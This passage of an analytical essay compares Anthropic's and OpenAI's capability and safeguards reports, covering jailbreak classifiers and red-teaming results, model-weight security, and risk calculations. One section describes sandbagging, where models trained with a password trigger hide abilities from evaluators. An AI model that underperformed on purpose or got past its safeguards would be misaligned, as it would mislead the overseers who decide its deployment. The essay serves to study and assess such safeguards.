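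The main safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers, which Anthropic trained on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. Slower, more powerful classifiers looked for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also paid $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch forums and black markets for them. It manually vetted the customers it exempted from the real-time classifiers. These classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

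### Evidence on the classifiers

In its largest published test, Anthropic challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

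Both tests used older classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, and the company acknowledged that they might be easier to beat. The public challenge also concerned chemical weapons, which the deployed classifiers did not yet cover. Anthropic therefore ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to release:

| Test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that approximate hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
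| VCT, a set of difficult virology questions | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions rewritten with known jailbreaks (10,000 examples) | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that drew out detailed answers | 98.3% (93.1% for the older classifiers) |

Anthropic did not expect to block every question in the two public sets, because their creators had left out the most dangerous ones. The higher figures for jailbreaks are encouraging, but they measure resistance to attacks that Anthropic already knew about. Staff and outside testers found a few new jailbreaks that might have been effective, and Anthropic reported that it could fix all of them.

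Anthropic relied on responding quickly to new attacks. In an experiment with about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also raised the rate of wrongly blocked requests on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

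Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model less useful. It asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the search-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautioned that other jailbreaks might work better.

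The public challenge gives weaker support for the same claim. Successful jailbreaks produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model did on seven of the eight questions. But the testers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so they had no reason to seek more detail.

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This prediction was the closest it came to estimating residual risk, but it does not cover how many people would use such a jailbreak or how much harm they would do. An attacker who needs months of help would face frequent interruptions, but one who needs a single long session could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic considered private jailbreaks, stolen customer accounts and theft of the weights unlikely, but gave no probabilities.

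Anthropic promised to reassess the argument at least once a year. It listed seven things to watch, including changes in its threat models, leaked credentials and the price of jailbreaks on black markets. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But the published list includes no numerical levels, even though the monitoring criterion required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable.

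### Security for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for the Security Standard. The most unusual was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a slow enough connection would give Anthropic time to notice and stop a theft. This limit was still preliminary in May 2025. Employees who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically.

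Security staff made up 5.2% of Anthropic's workforce, near the bottom of the range it had expected to need. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls.

### The change to the insider rule

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard. The original version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the new version covered only insiders without such access.

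Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". It argued that universal jailbreaks were a more likely source of biological danger than theft, and added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. For the first AI research threshold, it argued that the main danger was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on stolen weights.

In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) criticised the timing, objecting that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Outsiders did not know how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase that Anthropic did not explain, and it might have been a large share of the technical staff. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against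 organised crime without being protected against its own staff. The rule on second approvals partly answers this objection, because it makes a single stolen account less useful.

Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's reasons. As models become more valuable, thieves may steal them for commercial reasons, and the weights could then spread to people who want weapons. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. The second point is stronger, because ASL-3 security would have to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, and by then the model might be able to do much of a researcher's work. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic's position on Opus 4, which the company had placed under ASL-3 because of biological risk.

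The timing of the change also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had not met the original standard when it found that it could not rule out ASL-3. Missing the standard would have broken its policy unless it had adequate interim measures in place. The timing does not prove a breach, and Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might have used temporary protections.

Six months later, the new wording caused another dispute. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights are only as secure as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of its cloud environments and pointed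 to the May change. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, considered the threat outside the policy's scope because people at a partner company could count as insiders.

Habryka thought "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own staff. That would mean perhaps 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 if the term included people at cloud companies. Karnofsky doubted the larger figure and had taken the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights. But Anthropic's definition refers to access to the systems that process the weights. Karnofsky asked around without finding out why, and promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

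## Why assess capabilities and safeguards separately

Anthropic's capability report relies on tests of what a model can do without its refusals, and its safeguards report relies on tests of how well the safeguards withstand attack. A company could instead run the same tests without the safeguards and then with them, and compare the scores. OpenAI chose that method in its first Preparedness Framework but dropped it in April 2025, when it adopted Anthropic's two-report structure.

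### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

In December 2023 OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the copy of its framework in AGORA's database, OpenAI planned to rate each category low, medium, high or critical, both before and after "mitigation", and show both ratings on a scorecard. OpenAI used the term for measures such as refusals, limits on who could use the model, and the removal of material from its training data.

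OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations for its ratings before and after mitigation, but on different versions of the model. For the first rating, it would test base models with tailored prompts, and also test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. For the second, it would test the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Security measures depended on the rating before mitigation, which makes sense because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

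The rule for release was the weak point because OpenAI had defined its levels as abilities. In the weapons category, a medium model gave meaningfully better help to experts, while a high model could give such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Rating a model as medium because of its safeguards therefore meant treating it like a less capable model. But anyone who got past the safeguards could use abilities that a less capable model wouldn't have.

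Some safeguards would not have affected the scores. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted users might be enough to lower a high rating to medium. That would change who could use the model, but not how it answered the test questions.

In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI called re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach", without explaining the flaw, and promised a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. Under the 2023 framework, testers were supposed to look for the worst known case in the safeguarded model as well, which could have included jailbreaks. But the score would then have depended on how hard the testers attacked the model, and the scorecard's levels did not account for this.

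### A worked example

In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80 of 100 hazardous questions when testers remove its refusals, and 4 when its safeguards are on. The drop suggests that the safeguards have removed 95% of the danger, but then someone finds a jailbreak that raises the score to 60. The table compares this model with two other invented ones.

| Invented model | Refusals removed | Safeguards on | Safeguards on, with the best known jailbreak |
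|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, with fragile safeguards | 80 | 4 | 60 |
| Capable, with robust safeguards | 80 | 4 | 10 |
| Not very capable | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Re-running the test gives all three models a score of 4, but only the last would be harmless if someone stole it, and the first becomes dangerous as soon as the jailbreak spreads. The re-run tests what happens when people ask a dangerous question directly and accept a refusal, but a determined attacker would not accept one. Even the jailbreak scores leave out how much work the jailbreak took, and one that takes ten minutes to find is a much bigger problem than one that takes 500 hours.

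A company also can't tell how well its safeguards work together by testing each one alone. Suppose one filter stops 90% of harmful attempts and another stops 80%. If they fail independently, 10% of attempts get past the stronger filter and a fifth of those get past the other, so 2% succeed. But if every attempt that gets past the stronger filter also gets past the weaker one, because the same jailbreak defeats both, 10% succeed and the weaker filter adds nothing. Testing each filter alone would give 90% and 80% in both cases.

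The difference between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai studied ways to train models to behave well, not misuse filters, and tentatively concluded that many of those methods share weaknesses. A company can find out whether its filters also share weaknesses only by attacking the whole system.

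### The argument for separation

The case for two assessments has five premises:

1. Showing that a model lacks an ability requires different evidence from showing that attackers cannot reach an ability it has.
2. Gathering the two kinds of evidence requires different testers.
3. If testers leave a model's refusals in place, a low score can hide a dangerous ability.
4. A company can use the same safeguards for several models.
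5. Safeguards can weaken while the model's abilities stay the same, so the two assessments need updating at different times.

If these are true, a company should assess capabilities and safeguards separately and revise each assessment when its own evidence changes.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set out the whole argument for separate assessments, so it is reconstructed here from their policies and outside research. In its October 2024 change log, Anthropic said it introduced the reports because it expected that bringing together all the evidence about capabilities would give decision makers a more complete picture of the overall risk and make it easier to get feedback. These are good reasons to write a report, but they would support a single report just as well.

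The companies state some of the premises for assessing capabilities and safeguards separately. Anthropic required tests on models without safety mechanisms because those mechanisms could obscure dangerous abilities. OpenAI expected most releases to need few new safeguards because it would reuse many existing ones. It also wrote that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, which implies that a capability test is the wrong way to measure a safeguard.

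The points about testers and timing are mostly inferences, but they fit the companies' procedures. Anthropic's policy set separate schedules for updating the two assessments, and OpenAI had separate provisions for outsiders to test capabilities and to attack safeguards.

### Evidence that a model lacks an ability

Researchers call the reasoning behind a Capability Report an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines this as the claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous even if its developer released it openly and removed every restriction. A red team works out how people could cause harm with an unrestricted system, then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to complete to help them. The developer must show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that it will keep failing as people modify it after release. The developer must also show that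 its red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on arguments of this kind. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked one out in detail for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start with the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the system helps someone without expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They focus on the easiest routes to harm, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

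For each threat, Goemans and colleagues choose proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises (practice problems in hacking). They then decide how to run the tests, for example automatically or with people using the system. Along the way they list "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. A reviewer can then object to a particular step, for instance by arguing that the exercises are too unlike real attacks.

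This kind of argument gets weaker as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that as test results approach a threshold, developers should be less confident that the tests capture the dangerous ability, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model is not hiding what it can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's inconclusive score on the virology tasks is an example of a result close to a threshold.

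### Evidence that safeguards work

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks an ability, it has to show that attackers cannot easily use it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this by the effort needed to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent a route to disaster, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

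Clymer and colleagues test some safeguards separately from the others. If the developer kept banning its testers' accounts, the testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells the testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores instead. A different red team determines how much time to add by testing how hard it is to get a new account.

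Re-running a capability test would reveal none of this. The measure also shows differences between companies that capability scores would miss. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and type of risk. Some defences were robust while others could be broken quickly and cheaply, so an attacker refused by one model might try another.

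The two kinds of test also require different skills and incentives. Capability testers need expertise in a subject such as virology and a model that cooperates fully. Safeguard testers need to be good at evading controls, and Clymer and colleagues propose paying them large sums for succeeding and making sure they hold no shares in the company. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. It also suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team.

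This is a stronger reason to separate the people who attack safeguards from the people who build them than to separate capability testers from safeguard testers. Some people will be useful for both kinds of testing. For example, someone has to judge whether a jailbroken model's answers would help make a weapon, and the virologists who tested the model without safeguards may be the best people to do that.

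The evidence on timing is stronger. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers regularly reassess safeguards that were strong enough at release, since new jailbreaks may appear. Clymer and colleagues would keep a red team working for as long as the model is available. They simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could respond within a month would be fast enough in that case, but too slow if an attacker could cause a disaster within days.

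A model's capabilities also increase somewhat after release, because people keep finding better ways to use it. But these gains have different causes from new jailbreaks, and a company that waited for the next round of capability tests to recheck its safeguards could leave a broken one in place for months.

### Whether one good result is enough

A company can argue that a model is safe either because it is harmless without safeguards or because its safeguards are reliable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies still need both sets of test results in order to plan. Weak safeguards on a harmless model may be inadequate for the next model if it is more dangerous, and testing a well-guarded model's capabilities helps a company judge how much harm the model could do if stolen.

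Bowen and colleagues compared four models on chemistry. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
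|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

Both scores are needed to tell these models apart, because o1 is close to GPT-4o in ability and close to the less capable Claude and Gemini models in compliance. If a score of 60% on the multiple-choice questions indicated too much danger, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before release, while the priorities for o1 would be protecting its weights and looking for new attacks. Bowen and colleagues offered these results as an illustration, not a verdict on the models, and the sample of 39 requests is small.

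Bowen and colleagues also praised OpenAI for setting a valuable precedent by publishing detailed comparisons of o1 before and after mitigation. A month later, OpenAI rejected re-running capability tests as a way to judge safeguards. The two positions are compatible, because the comparison usefully shows how often a model refuses but not how well the refusals withstand an attack. Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to test how easily people could get around the safeguards as well.

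### Combining the two results

A more serious objection is that risk depends on capabilities and safeguards together, so two separate reports don't give a company the overall risk assessment it needs to make a decision.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this through what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm a system adds to the world in a year. They calculate the risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

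where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model at all.

Capability tests help to show how quickly an attacker's chance of success, p(t), rises with time t when the model is unguarded. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests of that model. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and some attackers will have given up by then.

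In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty people a year try to make a weapon, and each needs 300 answers from a model to have a 10% chance of success. At ten answers a day, this takes 30 days with an unguarded model. Half of the twenty persist that long, so one attempt a year succeeds on average. If jailbreaking adds 60 days and only a tenth of the twenty persist for 90 days, the average falls to 0.2 a year. The 10% comes from the capability assessment and the 60 days from the safeguards assessment, and a single score for the guarded model would not provide either number.

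Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They assume, for example, that a system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose cautious versions. The method works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers, which was also a weak point in Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.

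Researchers disagree about whether calculations like this are useful yet. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk thresholds because they thought these would imply more rigour than the science could support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers and researchers have begun to explore using safeguard tests to estimate residual risk.

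The objection is therefore compatible with gathering the evidence separately, because even the uplift model uses separate inputs. But it does mean that a company needs a further step, in which someone combines the results and takes responsibility for the conclusion. In 2024 Anthropic did much of this step in advance by deciding which standard of protection each threshold required. OpenAI assigned the step to its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's later Risk Report brings everything together in one document.

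### How safeguards depend on capability findings

A safeguards report can depend on capability findings even when the two are reported separately. Anthropic left some state attackers out of its ASL-3 Security Standard because it expected capability testing to show that the model would add little to their power. If that testing was wrong, the Safeguards Report could show full compliance with a standard that left out an important attacker.

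Clymer and colleagues' example has the same structure. They assume that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route, and support this with experts' judgements of capability tests. They also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models at the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. The AI Security Institute expects most arguments about safeguards to include some claims that a model cannot do something, such as cause harm on its own initiative.

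A capability assessment can also depend on safeguards. Goemans and colleagues argued that a system lacked dangerous abilities, but they could not test for kinds of cyberattack that nobody had yet imagined. Their argument therefore relied in part on monitoring how people used the system after release and revising the case if new attacks appeared.

The line between capabilities and safeguards is also not always clear. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes filtering the training data and "unlearning", which means erasing specific dangerous knowledge from a model. Both work by reducing what the model can do. If they succeed, the effect should show up in a capability test, and the same improvement would be counted again in the Safeguards Report. If unlearning only makes the knowledge harder to bring out, the capability test may not detect that the model still has it.

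These links also limit how far a company can reuse its safeguards. Suppose its filters let 2% of harmful requests through. That may be acceptable for a model if a user would need hundreds of good answers to cause harm, but not for a more capable model that can provide a complete plan in one answer. The company can reuse its evidence about how the filters perform, but must decide again whether that performance is good enough. Separate assessments are still useful, as long as each Safeguards Report states which capability findings it relies on and the company reviews the report when those findings change.

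### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to answer because it can undermine both reports. If a model hides an ability during testing, the company will underestimate the danger and may choose safeguards that are too weak. In the invented weapons example, suppose an attacker who gets all 300 answers has a 50% chance of success rather than 10%. The expected number of successes with safeguards then rises from 0.2 to 1 a year, even though the safeguards work as well as the company believed.

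Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could catch models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which did not know which models had been trained this way, read the models' answers, tried different prompts and examined their internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

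Drawing out hidden capabilities was easier than identifying the sandbagging models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made it unreliable for detection. But a capability tester mainly needs to know how much a model can do, not why it scored badly. Training models only to stop refusing did not work. Yet removing refusals is the basic step in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability tests, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it could itself produce a model that no longer refuses openly but still underperforms.

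The experiment may exaggerate the problem in some ways and understate it in others. The first team trained its models to deceive, which may have made them harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident. But a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might resist the training that worked on these models. All the sandbagging models came from the same original model, and every test had clear correct answers, unlike much of the work of making a weapon.

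Merging the two reports would not solve this, because a combined assessment would rely on the same misleading scores. One response is to examine possible deception alongside the dangerous capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) does this in a sample safety case that covers both deceptive models and weapons capabilities, and draws on methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

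The order of the reports also matters. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a Safeguards Report only when the capability case failed, so a model that hid its abilities well enough to pass the first assessment would also have avoided the second. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing safeguards even on models that seem harmless, which would reduce this danger but add some unnecessary work. Anthropic came close to doing this when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

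## How OpenAI adapted the two reports in April 2025

In a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its "adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated RSP" (Responsible Scaling Policy). OpenAI used Anthropic's term, "Capability Report", in the footnote but "Capabilities Report" in the rest of the document.

The footnote is in a passage about what helped OpenAI decide how to handle severe risks, including the updated frameworks of "industry peers", so it is good evidence that Anthropic's reports influenced OpenAI. It does not show who at OpenAI proposed them, or why the company wanted two reports instead of one. OpenAI was more direct about Meta's framework, which it said had partly informed its own criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

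OpenAI said safeguards needed more attention because it expected its models to soon become capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It had previously relied on the models being too limited to pose such risks, even without safeguards.

In its announcement, OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as its old Preparedness Scorecard under a new name, and the Safeguards Report as an addition. This understates the change, since the 2023 scorecard had rated each model both with and without its safeguards.

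### The Capabilities Report

The framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if it is used only inside the company. An old model can also need a new assessment if OpenAI releases its weights or lets customers fine-tune it. The SAG decides unclear cases.

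OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every covered model before deployment. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI wanted automated tests because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without much new training. Anthropic had dealt with frequent updates by exempting models from full assessment unless they were notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed.

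OpenAI therefore kept prespecified scores six months after Anthropic had dropped them, but its scores are less binding than Anthropic's 2023 triggers were. Crossing an indicative threshold does not by itself require OpenAI to act. The SAG also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

Some of that evidence comes from "deep dives", which OpenAI uses to check whether the automated tests are measuring the right thing. A deep dive might involve expert red-teaming, a laboratory study of how much a model helps people, or an assessment by an outside organisation.

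OpenAI compiles the automated results, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into the Capabilities Report. The SAG can then find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend that OpenAI implement and assess the matching safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can instead find that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive before making a recommendation.

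OpenAI's burden of proof is weaker than Anthropic's. The SAG can end its review on low scores alone, so a test that misses a dangerous ability could let the model proceed without a Safeguards Report. OpenAI reduces this risk by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

In practice, OpenAI has sometimes used a standard closer to Anthropic's. In August, it tightened Astra's security because it could not rule out the Critical level, though it had only a few days of results and some expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

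### The Safeguards Report

To choose safeguards, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. It then finds one or more safeguards against each. Finally, it picks a method of measuring how well each safeguard works and a threshold for deciding whether the safeguard works well enough.

The Safeguards Report must match each route to harm with safeguards and security controls, detail how effective they are, assess the residual risk of the deployment and state any notable limitations in the evidence.

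OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about misuse. The robustness claim is that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The usage monitoring claim is that OpenAI would catch malicious users before they did an unacceptable amount of harm. The trust-based access claim is that the people with access will not use the model in a way that creates the risk. OpenAI has a separate set of claims for a misaligned model, one that causes harm without a malicious user.

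OpenAI suggests evidence for each claim but does not require any particular kind. For robustness, it might record how often red-teamers succeed with given resources. For monitoring, it might measure how quickly it fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can create without being detected. For trust-based access, it might release the model to gradually larger groups and watch for abuse.

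A single claim can be enough to cover a route to harm. OpenAI calls layered protection a principle, while Anthropic's 2024 deployment standard required it.

OpenAI treats security more like Anthropic does, with a list of required practices. For a High model, these include strict limits on access to the weights, approval of critical changes by more than one person, staff on call at all hours and regular outside audits. Anthropic's 2024 security standard required only plans for audits. But many of OpenAI's practices are general principles, such as "defense in depth", and unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not list which attackers it excludes.

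The SAG decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers how capable the model is, the harm that could follow, how effective the safeguards are, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of deployment, such as releasing the model to fewer people. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

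The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot block a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

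### Other companies' models as a baseline

OpenAI considers other companies' models when it judges safeguards, but not when it measures biological capability, where its baseline is the tools available in 2021. To judge safeguards, the SAG reviews those models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how well their developers safeguard them. It could therefore find the same safeguards insufficient if OpenAI's model were the only one past a threshold, but sufficient if several others were already available without safeguards.

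To lower its own requirements after a rival's release, OpenAI must announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk and share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than the rival, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet that condition. The condition on overall risk would then be the main limit, and it is weakest in that case because a second dangerous model adds less risk when the first is already easy to get.

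The framework is also unclear about when these conditions apply. The SAG could take rival models into account in an ordinary finding that a release is safe enough, without deciding that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. OpenAI might then not have to announce anything.

### How the two companies' reports differ

The table compares Anthropic's October 2024 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

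| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof for capabilities | The company must show that the model is far enough below each threshold | The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and may stop if automated scores are low |
| Test for safeguards | Conformity with a standard, such as ASL-3 | Residual risk low enough for the deployment, plus a list of security practices |
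| When the capability report is required | After a full assessment of a notably more capable model | Before every covered deployment |
| When the safeguards report is required | When the capability case fails | When a model reaches a threshold and existing reports do not cover the risks |
| Reuse of safeguards | One report for each standard that a threshold triggers, re-approved at least once a year | Expected for most deployments, with a review if evidence suggests the safeguards are failing |
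| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person, on the SAG's advice |
| Who sees the reports | The two officers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with summaries for most staff and the public | The SAG and leadership; the board committee can ask for them, staff can request a summary and the public gets selected findings |

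The difference between the two companies' tests for safeguards has the largest practical effect. Anthropic fixed its standard in advance, whereas OpenAI has to decide each time how much risk is acceptable. Deciding case by case lets OpenAI adapt to an unusual deployment, such as a model available only to vetted laboratories, but gives outsiders less to check its decisions against.

Reusing safeguards also creates a tension in OpenAI's rules. A later model may fall outside the framework if an earlier Safeguards Report already covers its risks, yet OpenAI lists every frontier release as covered. The sensible interpretation is that each frontier model still needs a Capabilities Report, but OpenAI can rely on safeguards it has already tested. The SAG should still check that those safeguards are enough for the new model.

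### How much assurance is enough

Zach Stein-Perlman gave an early assessment in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Stein-Perlman thought the new framework had a more sensible structure and reflected a clearer view of how tests and safeguards fit together. The post called the old plan for checking safeguards against misuse "deeply confused".

The main criticism was that OpenAI did not say how much assurance its safeguards had to provide. It required safeguards for a High model to sufficiently minimise the risk. AI Lab Watch pointed out that this would be the right requirement at any dangerous level of capability, so it does not specify what High protection involves. The efficacy thresholds could supply the missing detail, but OpenAI chooses them for each deployment and the framework gives no values for them.

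Stein-Perlman found the capability side vague too. The biological threshold requires a model to enable novices to create a threat, which could mean one novice in ten thousand or all of them. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. Stein-Perlman suggested adding a safety buffer to the scores to allow for better elicitation later. Anthropic's forecasting requirement served a similar purpose, though informally.

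Some of the evidence OpenAI suggests is also less useful for judging whether safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. For example, few jailbreaks in past deployments would be weak evidence that a determined team couldn't repeatedly get past a new model's safeguards. That evidence is more useful for harms that would require many people to misuse the model, because a low rate of jailbreaks then limits the total damage.

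The 2025 framework has weaker provisions for outside checks than the 2023 version. OpenAI had promised to have qualified, independent third parties audit its scorecard evaluations, but Stein-Perlman reported that it ignored this promise. OpenAI now commits to outside testing only when it decides that a deployment warrants such testing and suitable testers are available, which Stein-Perlman called "weaker but more honest". Stein-Perlman also expected the SAG and the board to have little power to stop OpenAI's leaders from doing what they wanted.

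These objections would apply equally to a single report with the same undefined standard. Separating the reports makes the lack of a defined standard easier to see, because the capabilities report ends in a finding about a defined threshold, while the safeguards report ends in a judgement without one.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI keeps the two reports internal. In April 2025 it said it would continue to publish its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier model, but the framework commits it to publishing only selected information, which it may redact or summarise. Outsiders therefore have to judge the process mainly from system cards.

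In July 2025, OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the associated safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The product combined web browsing, research and a terminal for running code.

The fullest example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. Its Preparedness Framework section has one part on capabilities and another on safeguards. OpenAI calls the safeguards part a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report and says it left out details that could help attackers. The internal report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

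### The capability findings for Astra

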